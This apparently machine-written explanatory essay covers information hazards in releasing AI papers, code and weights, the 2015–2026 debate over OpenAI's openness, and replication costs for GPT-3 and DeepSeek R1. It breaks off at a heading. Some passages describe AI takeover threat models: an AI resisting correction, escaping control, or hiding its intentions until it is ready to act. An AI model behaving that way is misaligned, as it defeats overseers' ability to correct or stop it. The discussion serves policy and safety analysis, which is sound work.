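# Information hazards of publishing AI code: whether releasing a capable system helps developers of unsafe AI

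## What gets published, and what an information hazard is

AI researchers at companies and universities publish papers about their methods and release the programs that train their models, and some companies put finished models online for anyone to download. Other developers build on this material, most of them to do research or sell a product. But a public release is also available to groups that would build very powerful AI without the safety work a cautious group would insist on, and it may save them time and money.

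An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In AI, concern about such hazards became a public dispute in 2015 and 2016, after the company OpenAI launched with "open" in its name.

### What a developer can publish

Imagine a company that has trained a new AI system, one that can take on a week of a software engineer's work and finish it alone. Like most current systems it is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights over and over until the outputs are good. The company could keep all of this to itself, or it could publish any of the following:

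- The news that the system works. A rival learns that the goal is within reach and finds it easier to justify spending money on it.
- The idea behind it, say a new way of rewarding the model during training. A capable team can try to work out the details.
- A paper. Readers learn how the parts fit together and which experiments supported the design, so they can avoid some dead ends.
- The training code. Anyone with enough data and compute (processing power) can train a similar system.
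- The code for running it. Together with the weights, this makes the model perform tasks, and it may include the programs that let the model use tools and act as an agent.
- The weights. The recipient gets the product of the training without paying for it, and can alter the model by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on chosen examples.
- The data. Another developer can train its own model on the same material.
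- The safety methods, such as tests for dangerous behaviour. Other developers can make their own systems safer at less cost.

Code for running a model is much easier to replace than the model's weights. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), other developers can write their own version of the code or have a chatbot write it, and it need not match the original. Producing weights requires paying for training. The same paper puts the cost of training Llama-2-70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, at between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, and the cost of renting hardware to run it at about $4 an hour. A developer who downloads the weights pays only to run the model, while one who has only the training code must still pay the full cost of training. In 2023, few organisations could afford to train a frontier model.

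Training code also has several parts. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, separates the programs that clean and filter the data, the program that defines the training, and the libraries that spread the work over many machines. A developer could publish one of these and keep the others private.

Developers often call the design choices, settings and training steps that make a system work its recipe. No single published item contains the whole recipe. The paper outlines it, the code has the exact settings, and the data are what the system learns from. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published nearly everything for a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, including training logs and intermediate versions of the weights. They report that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took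 about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at rental prices. That figure mostly covers carrying out a recipe the team had already chosen, and leaves out further research ideas that could have lengthened the schedule considerably.

### True information that may do harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm".

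Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information. A false report that a poisonous drug is safe can kill people, but it is not an information hazard. For an AI release, "true" means roughly that the code runs and the method does what the paper claims, so any danger comes from the work being sound.

The definition refers only to a "risk" of harm, so it does not imply that the harm will happen or that it would outweigh the good. Bostrom catalogued ways that knowledge can hurt people but left open how common or serious they are. He wrote that in many cases "the best response is no response", since the benefits of information may be so large that society still puts too little effort into finding and sharing it. He also warned that rules restricting information have often served special interests. Calling a release an information hazard is therefore not a sufficient reason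 to withhold it.

Bostrom sorted the hazards partly by the form the information takes, and four of the forms fit the imaginary company's list fairly well.

A data hazard is a risk from spreading specific data. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. In AI, the clearest example is a model's weights, and another is training code with its exact settings. Anyone who obtains these needs less insight, because someone else has already worked out the details.

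An idea hazard does not require such detail. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. The company's new training idea is an idea hazard, and so is the bare news that it worked, because showing that something is possible can make it more likely that someone will try to copy it and succeed. The size of this hazard depends heavily on who receives the information. A one-sentence description of a training method may be almost all a rival laboratory needs, but a hobbyist can do very little with it.

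An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. An adversary has to search among countless ways of doing harm, so pointing out a promising one helps them. Suppose the company's idea had sat for six years in an obscure paper, one among thousands. The company would show every rival where to look by announcing that this was the idea that worked. Clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, because someone who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

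A template hazard comes from an example that others imitate. Bostrom meant, among other things, a firm's processes and organisation, which a competitor can copy without seeing a blueprint. Papers contain a fair number of such examples. Ettinger and colleagues, for instance, describe how they tested individual data sources separately and then judged candidate mixtures in central trials, and another laboratory could adopt that method without using any of their code. Good and bad safety habits presumably spread in the same way. A laboratory that skips its safety tests and still succeeds also sets an example that others may follow.

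### Misuse, and help to developers

A release can lead to harm in two ways. Someone may misuse the released system, for example to write malware or run scams. Or a developer may use the release to build a more capable and less safe system that the original company would not have built. Unlike many people who misuse a system, this developer may not intend harm, but may be in a hurry and wrong about whether the new system will do what its makers want.

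Bostrom's typology covers both. It lists forms of information and also effects, including the enemy hazard, where an adversary learns something and grows stronger, and the development hazard, which requires no enemy and arises when progress in a field gives people new capabilities that have bad results. Bostrom says the typology can include risks from AI as risks of dangerous technological development, and describes the creation of AI with general reasoning powers beyond those of humans as an existential risk, one that threatens humanity's survival or its long-term potential.

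Much of the writing on releases concerns misuse, which shapes the categories it uses. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) loosely adapted Bostrom's types to machine learning and ranked them by the sort of adversary each one helps. Their product hazard is software that people with minimal skill can use directly for harm. Their data hazard helps adversaries who have some technical ability but no access to high-quality researchers, and their attention hazard helps people who had not realised that the technology was of any use to them. Their list omits the idea hazard, which matters a great deal to a rival laboratory. The omission makes sense for scams and fake videos, but it would be a serious gap in an account of who builds the next system. The information-hazard argument about AI code concerns help to the people who build AI, and it covers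 misuse only where the two overlap.

A release can carry little risk of misuse but a serious risk of helping developers of unsafe AI, or the reverse. A paper that shows how to train a model with half the compute is no use to a scammer, but it lets a laboratory with its own data centre train twice as much. The weights of a small voice-cloning model are immediately useful to fraudsters but of little interest to anyone trying to build more general AI.

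Safeguards also affect the two hazards differently. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, removing harmful examples from the training data can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. This helps against misuse but does little about a developer who wants the model for its skill at programming, since the company meant to release that skill. Serious misuse might also take only a handful of runs on rented hardware, whereas training a new frontier system takes a great deal of compute whatever anyone has published.

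Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, so a developer with no bad intent may end up with a less safe model than the one it downloaded. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases its own models openly, produced the framework together. It covers misuse and accidents. They deliberately left out loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make this worse than proprietary release does.

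That is probably right about how little direct evidence there is. But the lack of evidence is less reassuring here than it would be for misuse, where investigators can look for victims and trace the tools. If a release brings a dangerous system forward by six months, nobody will find evidence of that effect before the system exists, and they may not find any afterward.

### Open source and open weight

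People often call any downloadable model "open source". The term comes from software, where it has meant since 1998 that anyone may view, use, change and pass on the source code, the human-readable text of a program. It fits AI awkwardly because the code for running a model reveals little about what the model can do, and the weights do not show how the developer produced them.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source software, has also written one for open source AI. Under this definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer may withhold data it cannot legally share, as long as it describes them in full.

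An open-weight release includes much less. Users can download the weights, but usually not the data or the full training code. Most well-known "open" models are released this way. Meta's Llama models come with a restrictive licence and only the code for running them. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a group of open-source organisations, list Llama and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, as falling short of the Initiative's definition, and OLMo and Pythia as examples that count as open source.

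The difference matters more to developers than to people intent on misuse, who mainly need weights that run. Many releases fall in between. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, weights). *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company described it as the world's first open-source model of its size class. Moonshot also released a technical report and, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, parts of its infrastructure, including a library for communication between parts of the model and tools for running AI agents at scale. The Initiative asks for the complete code, so these parts do not meet its standard. They might still be very useful to a rival laboratory, but they would matter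 little to a scammer.

Calling a release "open" gives only a rough idea of how much it helps other developers. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, each of which is a matter of degree. A company can share its safety techniques freely while disclosing little else.

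### Why nobody can recall a release

A company cannot take back weights it has put on the internet. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, motivated people can still find copies that others have saved or reposted. Even weights given a limited release can become public. Meta at first gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved case by case, and a week later someone leaked them.

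After an open-weight release, the company also can't correct a flaw for every user at once or switch the system off, as it could if it ran the system only on its own servers. It can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it.

Ovadya and Whittlestone call the general pattern an access ratchet, since people who gain access to a technology generally keep it. A developer can open a closed model next year, but it cannot undo a release, as Tse and colleagues also stress. This is a reason to wait when the consequences are unclear. The strength of that reason depends on what would be lost by waiting and on whether somebody else is about to publish the same thing.

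Papers and ideas are at least as hard to take back as weights. Weights lose much of their value when better models arrive, but developers may well use a good training method to build those better models. The company that published the method cannot withdraw it from people who have understood it.

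## The argument against open release, from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI launched as a non-profit laboratory on 11 December 2015. Its founders, including the investor Sam Altman and the industrialist Elon Musk, said they would give away what they made. Six days later the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He argued that giving away AI research would let the least careful developer decide how fast the field moved. Within about two weeks the head of a rival laboratory had sent the essay to Musk. Alexander withdrew part of this argument in 2026.

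### The founders' case for openness

OpenAI said in its founding statement that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", as reproduced in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). Alexander's quotation of the line ended at "as possible", without "safely". Altman was less guarded than the statement in a launch interview with the journalist Steven Levy, saying that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

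Levy asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in much the same way. He feared a single AI far more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. Musk told Levy that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes the remark from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, along with Isaacson's explanation that Musk wanted OpenAI's source code open so that lots of people could build systems on it.

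The founders had also discussed exceptions in private. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an October 2015 email in which Altman proposed a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. A month later he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released technology that might endanger humanity. Alexander, who could not have known of these plans, ended his essay by hoping that OpenAI's leaders had some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

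### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander opens with a parable. In the 1920s, a group of rich and clever people worry that one nation will get the atomic bomb first and rule the world. A monopoly looks likely because uranium is scarce, so their physicists invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T car. However, a small mistake in building it blows up the hemisphere. The group mails instructions to every household, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

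For AI, Alexander replaces Levy's villain with a race between two developers. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and is willing to test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral need not wish anyone harm, but he mistakenly ignores this danger and wants to finish first. He would win any fair race because he skips years of testing. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would see what was at stake and join Dr. Good, giving him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes the basic principles while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them, run them on his supercomputer and finish at once.

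Alexander replied that Altman and Musk took control for granted. Everyone in the interview talked about who would "use" a superhuman intelligence, he wrote, "as if it were a microwave or something". If Dr. Evil could use one, that would be wonderful news, because somebody would have solved the problem of controlling it. His example of imperfect control was Google Maps, which after years of refinement still occasionally directed people off a cliff. Google can patch a map, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist the patch, even if it understood that they had never intended its goal. People also can't rely on a large number of uncontrolled AIs to protect them from other AIs.

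Altman's picture also requires a period in which many AIs of similar strength coexist. Alexander thought a hard takeoff might skip that period. He imagined an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has begun building a ring around the sun by 1 February. He argued mostly from evolution. On a scale of evolutionary effort with modern humans at 100, he put cows at 90 and chimpanzees at 99, so nearly all the differences that matter in practice fall between chimpanzees and humans. He suggested that once researchers had the basic principles, they might only need to increase the number of simulated neurons in the program, and then multiply it by ten.

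This analogy is loose. The essay also omits the cost of the processors needed to run ten times as many neurons.

Alexander also doubted that the danger OpenAI wanted to prevent was serious enough to justify the risk. He argued that if AI improves slowly, a government can regulate or break up a company that grows too strong. If it improves so quickly that one company could defeat the US military before anyone reacted, the world is in a hard takeoff, when sharing the research is most dangerous. This argument leaves out some intermediate cases, such as a company that gathers power over several years with its government's help. Alexander was fairly relaxed about that sort of outcome, since he did not consider Google taking over the world to be on the same scale as human extinction.

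### Five premises

Alexander did not set the argument out in steps. Rebuilt that way, it needs at least these:

1. Unsafe AI is quicker to build than safe AI.
2. A release lets a careless developer use a careful group's work at once.
3. The careless developer has the hardware.
4. Careful groups would be ahead if nobody published.
5. Takeoff is too fast for anyone to correct a mistake.

Some made-up numbers show how these fit together. Suppose a careful group has discovered how to build a very powerful AI and needs 24 months to test it. A careless rival would need 36 months to get there unaided, but only 3 months starting from published code. If the group keeps quiet, it finishes a year ahead. If it publishes on the first day, the rival finishes 21 months ahead. A release changes the winner only when

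time to build from the release < the careful group's testing time < time to build without it.

One premise of the argument is that safety work is slow. A rival that skips the safety tests finishes first only if the time it saves exceeds the time it needs to build from the release. If testing takes 2 months instead of 24, the careful group can publish everything and still finish first.

Suppose next that the careful group publishes only a thin paper, and the rival needs 30 months to turn it into a working system. The careful group still wins, but its margin falls from twelve months to six. The argument also depends on whether the published work leads to dangerous AI at all, which *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), a later restatement, treats as a separate condition. Its author thought that OpenAI and its main rival were probably not working on problems relevant to superintelligence,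 and that, if so, sharing the research was better than not sharing it.

The hardware premise is easy to overlook because the parable deliberately leaves it out. A rival with perfect code still needs a data centre to run it. If getting one takes him four years, the release does not help him in the race, because the careful group finished two years earlier.

Publication does less damage if careful groups are not in the lead. A rival who needs only 12 months unaided beats the careful group whether or not it publishes. The release brings the accident forward by nine months, which still does harm if other people would have used those months to prepare. If careless developers lead, releasing their work might help Dr. Good catch up. Alexander himself gives some reason to doubt that careful groups lead. Near the end of his essay, he reports his impression, from talking to people in the field, that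 teams led by "various Dr. Amorals" were already moving faster than anyone had expected.

If takeoff is slow, finishing first is no longer decisive. A careless developer's system may misbehave while it is still weak enough to switch off, and others can learn from the accident. There is also time for the many AIs Altman envisaged to appear. Alexander conceded that OpenAI's plan made the most sense in this case. The plan would still require those AIs to be controllable, but people could practise on weaker systems before failures had serious consequences.

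An opponent can defeat this version of the argument by denying one of its premises, without showing that AI is safe. Earlier or more widespread development may still cause some harm.

### The emails of January 2016

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, emailed Musk about interviews in which OpenAI's founders had praised open source. According to the text in Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026), he wrote that openness was not "some sort of panacea" for safety and that there were good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous". He linked to Alexander's essay for the more obvious points and asked Musk for his counter-arguments.

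Hassabis, a competitor, had a commercial reason to dislike a laboratory that gave its work away. But Musk passed the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied within the hour. Sutskever summarised the essay as arguing that if there is a hard takeoff, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then a laboratory that publishes everything helps "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe kind.

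Sutskever's summary is good, and it improves on Alexander's original by making the hardware an explicit condition, whereas Alexander only mentions in passing that Dr. Amoral has a supercomputer. But Sutskever leaves out the premise that careful groups would otherwise be ahead.

Sutskever proposed changing the policy later rather than offering a counter-argument. He wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" about five minutes later.

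Publishing now and stopping later is a sensible compromise if the dangerous results all come late and the laboratory can tell when it has reached them. Both conditions are difficult to meet in the hard takeoff that Sutskever had just described. A laboratory whose system goes from cow-level to superhuman intelligence in a month has very little warning that it should stop publishing, and Dr. Amoral can still use whatever the laboratory published in earlier years. The compromise suits a slow takeoff much better, but the original argument against open release is also weaker in that case.

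The public learned of this exchange in stages. OpenAI (2024) published Sutskever's email and Musk's reply on 5 March 2024, shortly after Musk had sued the company for abandoning its founding mission. OpenAI presented them as evidence that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system roughly as capable as a person in all areas). In the main text of its post, OpenAI ended its quotation from Sutskever's email just before the remark about recruitment. Fortune (2024) reported that the emails showed Musk had agreed to the idea. The name of the person who had sent the essay was still redacted in copies of the court record that circulated later that year. The Verge lists the email chain, with Hassabis named, among the trial exhibits released on 1 May 2026, and Internal Tech Emails posted the text on 22 August.

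The single word "yup" is thin evidence of what Musk thought about openness, and both sides in the lawsuit had reasons to read a lot into it. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk about it at the trial, then asked whether his own AI company, xAI, had made its advanced Grok models open source. "No, but it will," Musk said. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that in May 2026 the jury found Musk had sued too late, and it did not settle what the founders had promised.

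OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that AGI would need vast amounts of compute, and hence billions of dollars a year. In January 2018, two years after the exchange with Hassabis, Andrej Karpathy raised a different objection to publishing. Karpathy, a founding researcher who had since moved to Musk's car company Tesla, warned in an email quoted by The Verge that OpenAI could not keep up with Google's spending. He wrote that a laboratory in this position might make things worse by continuing to publish, since Google could easily copy any advance and apply it "at scale".

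Karpathy was arguing for attaching OpenAI to Tesla, so this was partly a sales pitch. Still, his argument implies a different beneficiary from the one Alexander had worried about, the most careless person in the world. If compute is the bottleneck, a release mainly helps whoever already has the most compute, whether or not they are careful.

### Sutskever's change of view

When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, hardware, data and training method out of the technical report, citing both competition and safety. The next day Sutskever gave an interview to The Verge, which James Vincent published as *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach, Sutskever said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said it makes no sense to open-source AGI if it is going to be extremely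 powerful, and he expected that to be obvious to everyone within a few years.

This seems to follow from the 2016 email, but the reasons he gave were mostly different. He told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to make, he said, and many other companies wanted to do the same thing. When he did turn to safety, he described misuse, saying that someone who wished to could one day do great harm with such a model. He did not mention a hurried rival using OpenAI's work to build something it couldn't control. He also granted that the case for outside study had merit, and said it would be good for more people to examine the models.

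*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes texts from 2022 in which Sutskever complained that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and not going far enough "to really hurt" Stability AI, a start-up known for open releases. He wanted more openness then in order to damage a competitor, but by March 2023 he was defending secrecy chiefly as protection against competitors. A few texts can't show everything he believed, but they make his change of mind poor evidence that Alexander had been right, since commercial motives explain a good deal of it.

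OpenAI's change of mind has not lasted either. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports Altman's view of the company's secrecy in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had succeeded with openly released models. By the summer of 2026 OpenAI had signed an open letter in favour of open weights, along with Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and more than a hundred other companies. Sutskever's "few years" may not quite have passed, but the industry has so far moved away from his prediction.

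### Alexander's revision of 2026

The letter prompted Alexander to return to the subject in August 2026 with *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex. He now calls himself neutral on open weights. He doubts they can last, but would rather wait for this to become clear than spend political effort on a ban. As far as he knows, most AI safety organisations have also stayed quietly neutral.

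He explains the change in the last paragraph. He and several others had objected to OpenAI's original plan, he writes, because "we didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". They had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone with a copy could then become a frontier laboratory. Instead, he says, people who download a model can use it "but not improve upon it".

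Most people who can download a model cannot pay to train its successor. That mainly weakens the premise about hardware, because an internet connection is no longer enough for the most careless person in the world to set the pace of development. The premise that a release is useful at once is also weaker, because weights give followers a finished system but not the means of making a better one. Alexander's wording is a little too strong here, since anyone who can fine-tune a model can improve it at particular tasks. But they usually cannot train the next frontier model, which was the step he feared in 2015.

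Elsewhere in the essay he gives up the premise that careful groups would otherwise be safely ahead. He writes that nobody currently knows how to align AI, meaning how to make it reliably pursue what people want, so the big companies do not have a safe situation that hobbyists could ruin. Dr. Good may therefore have a lead without having a safe design to finish.

Alexander revises his view of takeoff less explicitly. He puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones and expects the gap to last. If companies do learn to align their own systems, he argues, those systems will have six months to warn people and prepare before an equally capable open model appears. In his 2015 example, AI went from cow-level to superhuman intelligence in one month. Six months of warning are useful only if takeoff is slower than that, and he doesn't argue that it will be. There would also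 be less warning if the gap narrowed.

He still thinks that safe AI takes longer to build and that preparing for superintelligence could take years of alignment research. He also still wants action in advance against an AI takeover, because a clever enough AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He thinks crime is different because the first serious attacks would alarm governments into responding. Waiting is therefore reasonable for people who misuse open models, but much harder to defend for a developer who might use those models to build an uncontrollable system, since there may be no smaller disaster first. For that danger, his neutrality depends on the hardware barrier and the six-month lead, and if either no longer holds, the old argument regains much of its force.

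The new essay is also about weights, while the old one covered AI findings in general, including training methods that save compute. Such methods mostly help companies that already own a data centre, and the hardware premise was never in doubt for them. That leaves a rich Dr. Amoral, much like the person in Sutskever's email, who has an overwhelming amount of hardware and too few scruples. How much a release helps him depends on how much work remains to build a frontier system once he has the code, the weights or the idea.

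## What published code, weights and ideas save a later developer

A follower, meaning a developer who builds on someone else's work, still has a bill of its own to pay. For a frontier model the bill has roughly six items:

- Finding the idea. A paper removes nearly all of this cost.
- Failed experiments. Companies try many designs and settings at small scale and drop most of them. A paper gives the main choices that survived, and code gives the exact settings. Weights spare a follower the experiments behind that one model, but they don't reveal which alternatives failed.
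- Engineering. Somebody has to write programs that keep thousands of processors busy and recover when some of them break. Training code replaces much of this work, though a follower with different hardware must rewrite part of it. AI agents that turn papers into code reduce the cost further.
- Data. Papers usually describe the data without including them. A full recipe, with the data and training logs as well as the paper and code, saves most of the work of collecting and filtering.
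- The final training run. Only the weights remove this cost.
- Adaptation. The follower still has to fine-tune the model for its own purposes and connect it to tools.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented. The first developer spends $1,000 million on a model, and each later column shows what a follower would pay, in millions of dollars, to get an equally good one.

| Item | Nothing published | Paper | Paper and code | Full recipe | Weights alone |
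|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the idea | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed experiments | 500 | 200 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Engineering | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Data | 100 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Final training run | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Adaptation | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **570** | **410** | **250** | **60** |

Weights are by far the cheapest route to the same system, but a later developer who wants a better system has to train again. If the successor needs a final run ten times as large, at $1,500 million, and the other items stay the same, it costs $2,350 million without help and $1,600 million with the full recipe. The recipe still saves $750 million, but that is about a third of the cost without help, compared with three quarters for the original system. A group that could never raise $2,350 million probably can't raise $1,600 million either.

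### How much of the bill is experiments

The example assumes that failed experiments cost more than the final run, and there is some evidence for this. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final runs of the models OpenAI released made up 9.6% of that. They made the same calculation for two smaller Chinese companies that had published their accounts before going public. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax, which spent $141 million, and 12.3% at Z.ai, which spent $216 million.

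A published recipe would save a follower at most 90% of OpenAI's costs, and probably much less. That 90% also paid for synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released, and some of that work was presumably for later systems. The OpenAI total is also uncertain, because Epoch AI took it from press reports of investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter of the year, and had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over.

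If followers could skip the experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their spending. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost they could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share MiniMax spent on final runs falls to about 12%, though this is an underestimate because they could not remove Hailuo's research costs from the total. Both companies had plenty of published work to learn from but still spent most of their research compute on something other than final runs.

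Finding an idea can take little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used for the experiments in the original papers. A limit of eight H100s, a standard AI processor, would still have allowed about half of the innovations. So would a limit on total compute equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, trained every model in their 2017 paper on one machine with eight processors.

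Barnett counted only reported experiments, so the failures are missing. Many of the papers also left others to test whether the idea still worked in a large model. Frontier laboratories' publications probably save later developers the most by showing the results of that second step. A small team can publish a new training method alongside a thousand others. When Meta or DeepSeek describes a finished model, later developers learn which of those methods worked at full scale.

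### Copying GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier at Rethink Priorities, found that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. It identified Meta's OPT-175B, which took 23 months, as the first successful replication of GPT-3 itself. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried to replicate GPT-3 and failed.

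Cottier's central estimates for the two projects were:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including trial and error | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta paid about an eighth of what OpenAI had paid. Much of the difference may be due to Meta's newer processors, which were up to six times as efficient, rather than to publication. Cottier also credited published insights and open-source software with making the job easier. The final training run was about a quarter of the total cost in both cases, so Meta does not seem to have skipped an unusual number of experiments. But the estimates are too rough to rely on for this, since the range for GPT-3's total cost is $15 million to $130 million.

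Followers faced different obstacles. DeepMind and Google already had the processors, engineers and data, but until OpenAI's paper they hadn't realized that such models were useful and would get predictably better with size. Everyone else mainly lacked compute, and after that, people who knew how to train large models. Cottier was 85% confident that in those two years nobody had publicly built a comparable model without the involvement of a company that did machine learning research and had more than $10 million.

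A larger compute budget could partly replace skill in replicating GPT-3. Cottier estimated that a group with $2 million for compute would have needed staff and hardware comparable to those of the top three to seven laboratories. A group with $10 million could have afforded more mistakes, and about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough.

Followers also benefited from releases other than GPT-3, such as datasets, smaller models and tools for splitting training over many machines. Cottier called this a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of such inputs speeds up the spread of the full model. This makes the effect of any single release hard to measure, because a tool that looks harmless may be the piece another developer was missing.

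### DeepSeek's R1 as a recipe

The best recent test began on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. OpenAI already sold such a model, o1, but had kept its training method secret. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained them. A day later, Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* presented the paper as instructions for building a similar model.

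The core of DeepSeek's method is simple. It gave an existing language model problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model made several attempts at each problem, and a program scored them. Training then made the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the group's average. The model developed habits such as checking its own work, though nobody had written out examples of them for it.

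The Daily Tribune (2025) reported that by 31 January a team at the University of California, Berkeley had reproduced a small version of the method for $30. According to Tom's Hardware, the team's smallest model, with 500 million parameters, only guessed an answer and stopped, while one with 1.5 billion learned techniques that raised its score. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a full experiment of this general kind that cost $5.44 on one rented processor, with all the code and settings in a public archive.

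Reproducing R1's training technique cost $30 on a small model that someone else had already trained. DeepSeek spent $294,000 on training R1, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, and about $6 million on its base model. Epoch AI used DeepSeek's own report to work out most of the $6 million, based on 2.66 million processor-hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips at about $2 an hour. Neither sum includes the cost of earlier research. DeepSeek's paper saved later developers the cost of finding the technique, but they still had to pay to train a base model unless they downloaded one.

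*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a review of the replications, notes that DeepSeek did not publish its training data or detailed settings. Other groups rebuilt both within about three months. Hugging Face set out to reproduce all three stages of the training in public. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes its results as competitive with R1.

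Zhang and colleagues collected scores that allow a fairly direct comparison. DeepSeek trained a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, on R1's answers, and it scored 72.6% on the 2024 questions of a hard American school mathematics competition. Two outside teams that started from similar models scored 72.7% and 73.0%. A third team used only 817 carefully chosen examples and scored 57.1%. The competition has just 30 questions, so the first three results are effectively the same.

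These followers started from weights that the Chinese company Alibaba had released and trained their models mostly on answers written by R1, a form of distillation. They matched DeepSeek's small model on mathematics but did not rebuild R1 itself. The replications are therefore strong evidence that withholding data and settings protects a published method for only a few months, but they provide little evidence about whether an outsider could have built the base model.

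R1 probably had its largest effect on developers who already had good base models. They could add reasoning to those models for a small fraction of what the models had cost. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all the year's work on reinforcement learning in language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another".

### Two leaks

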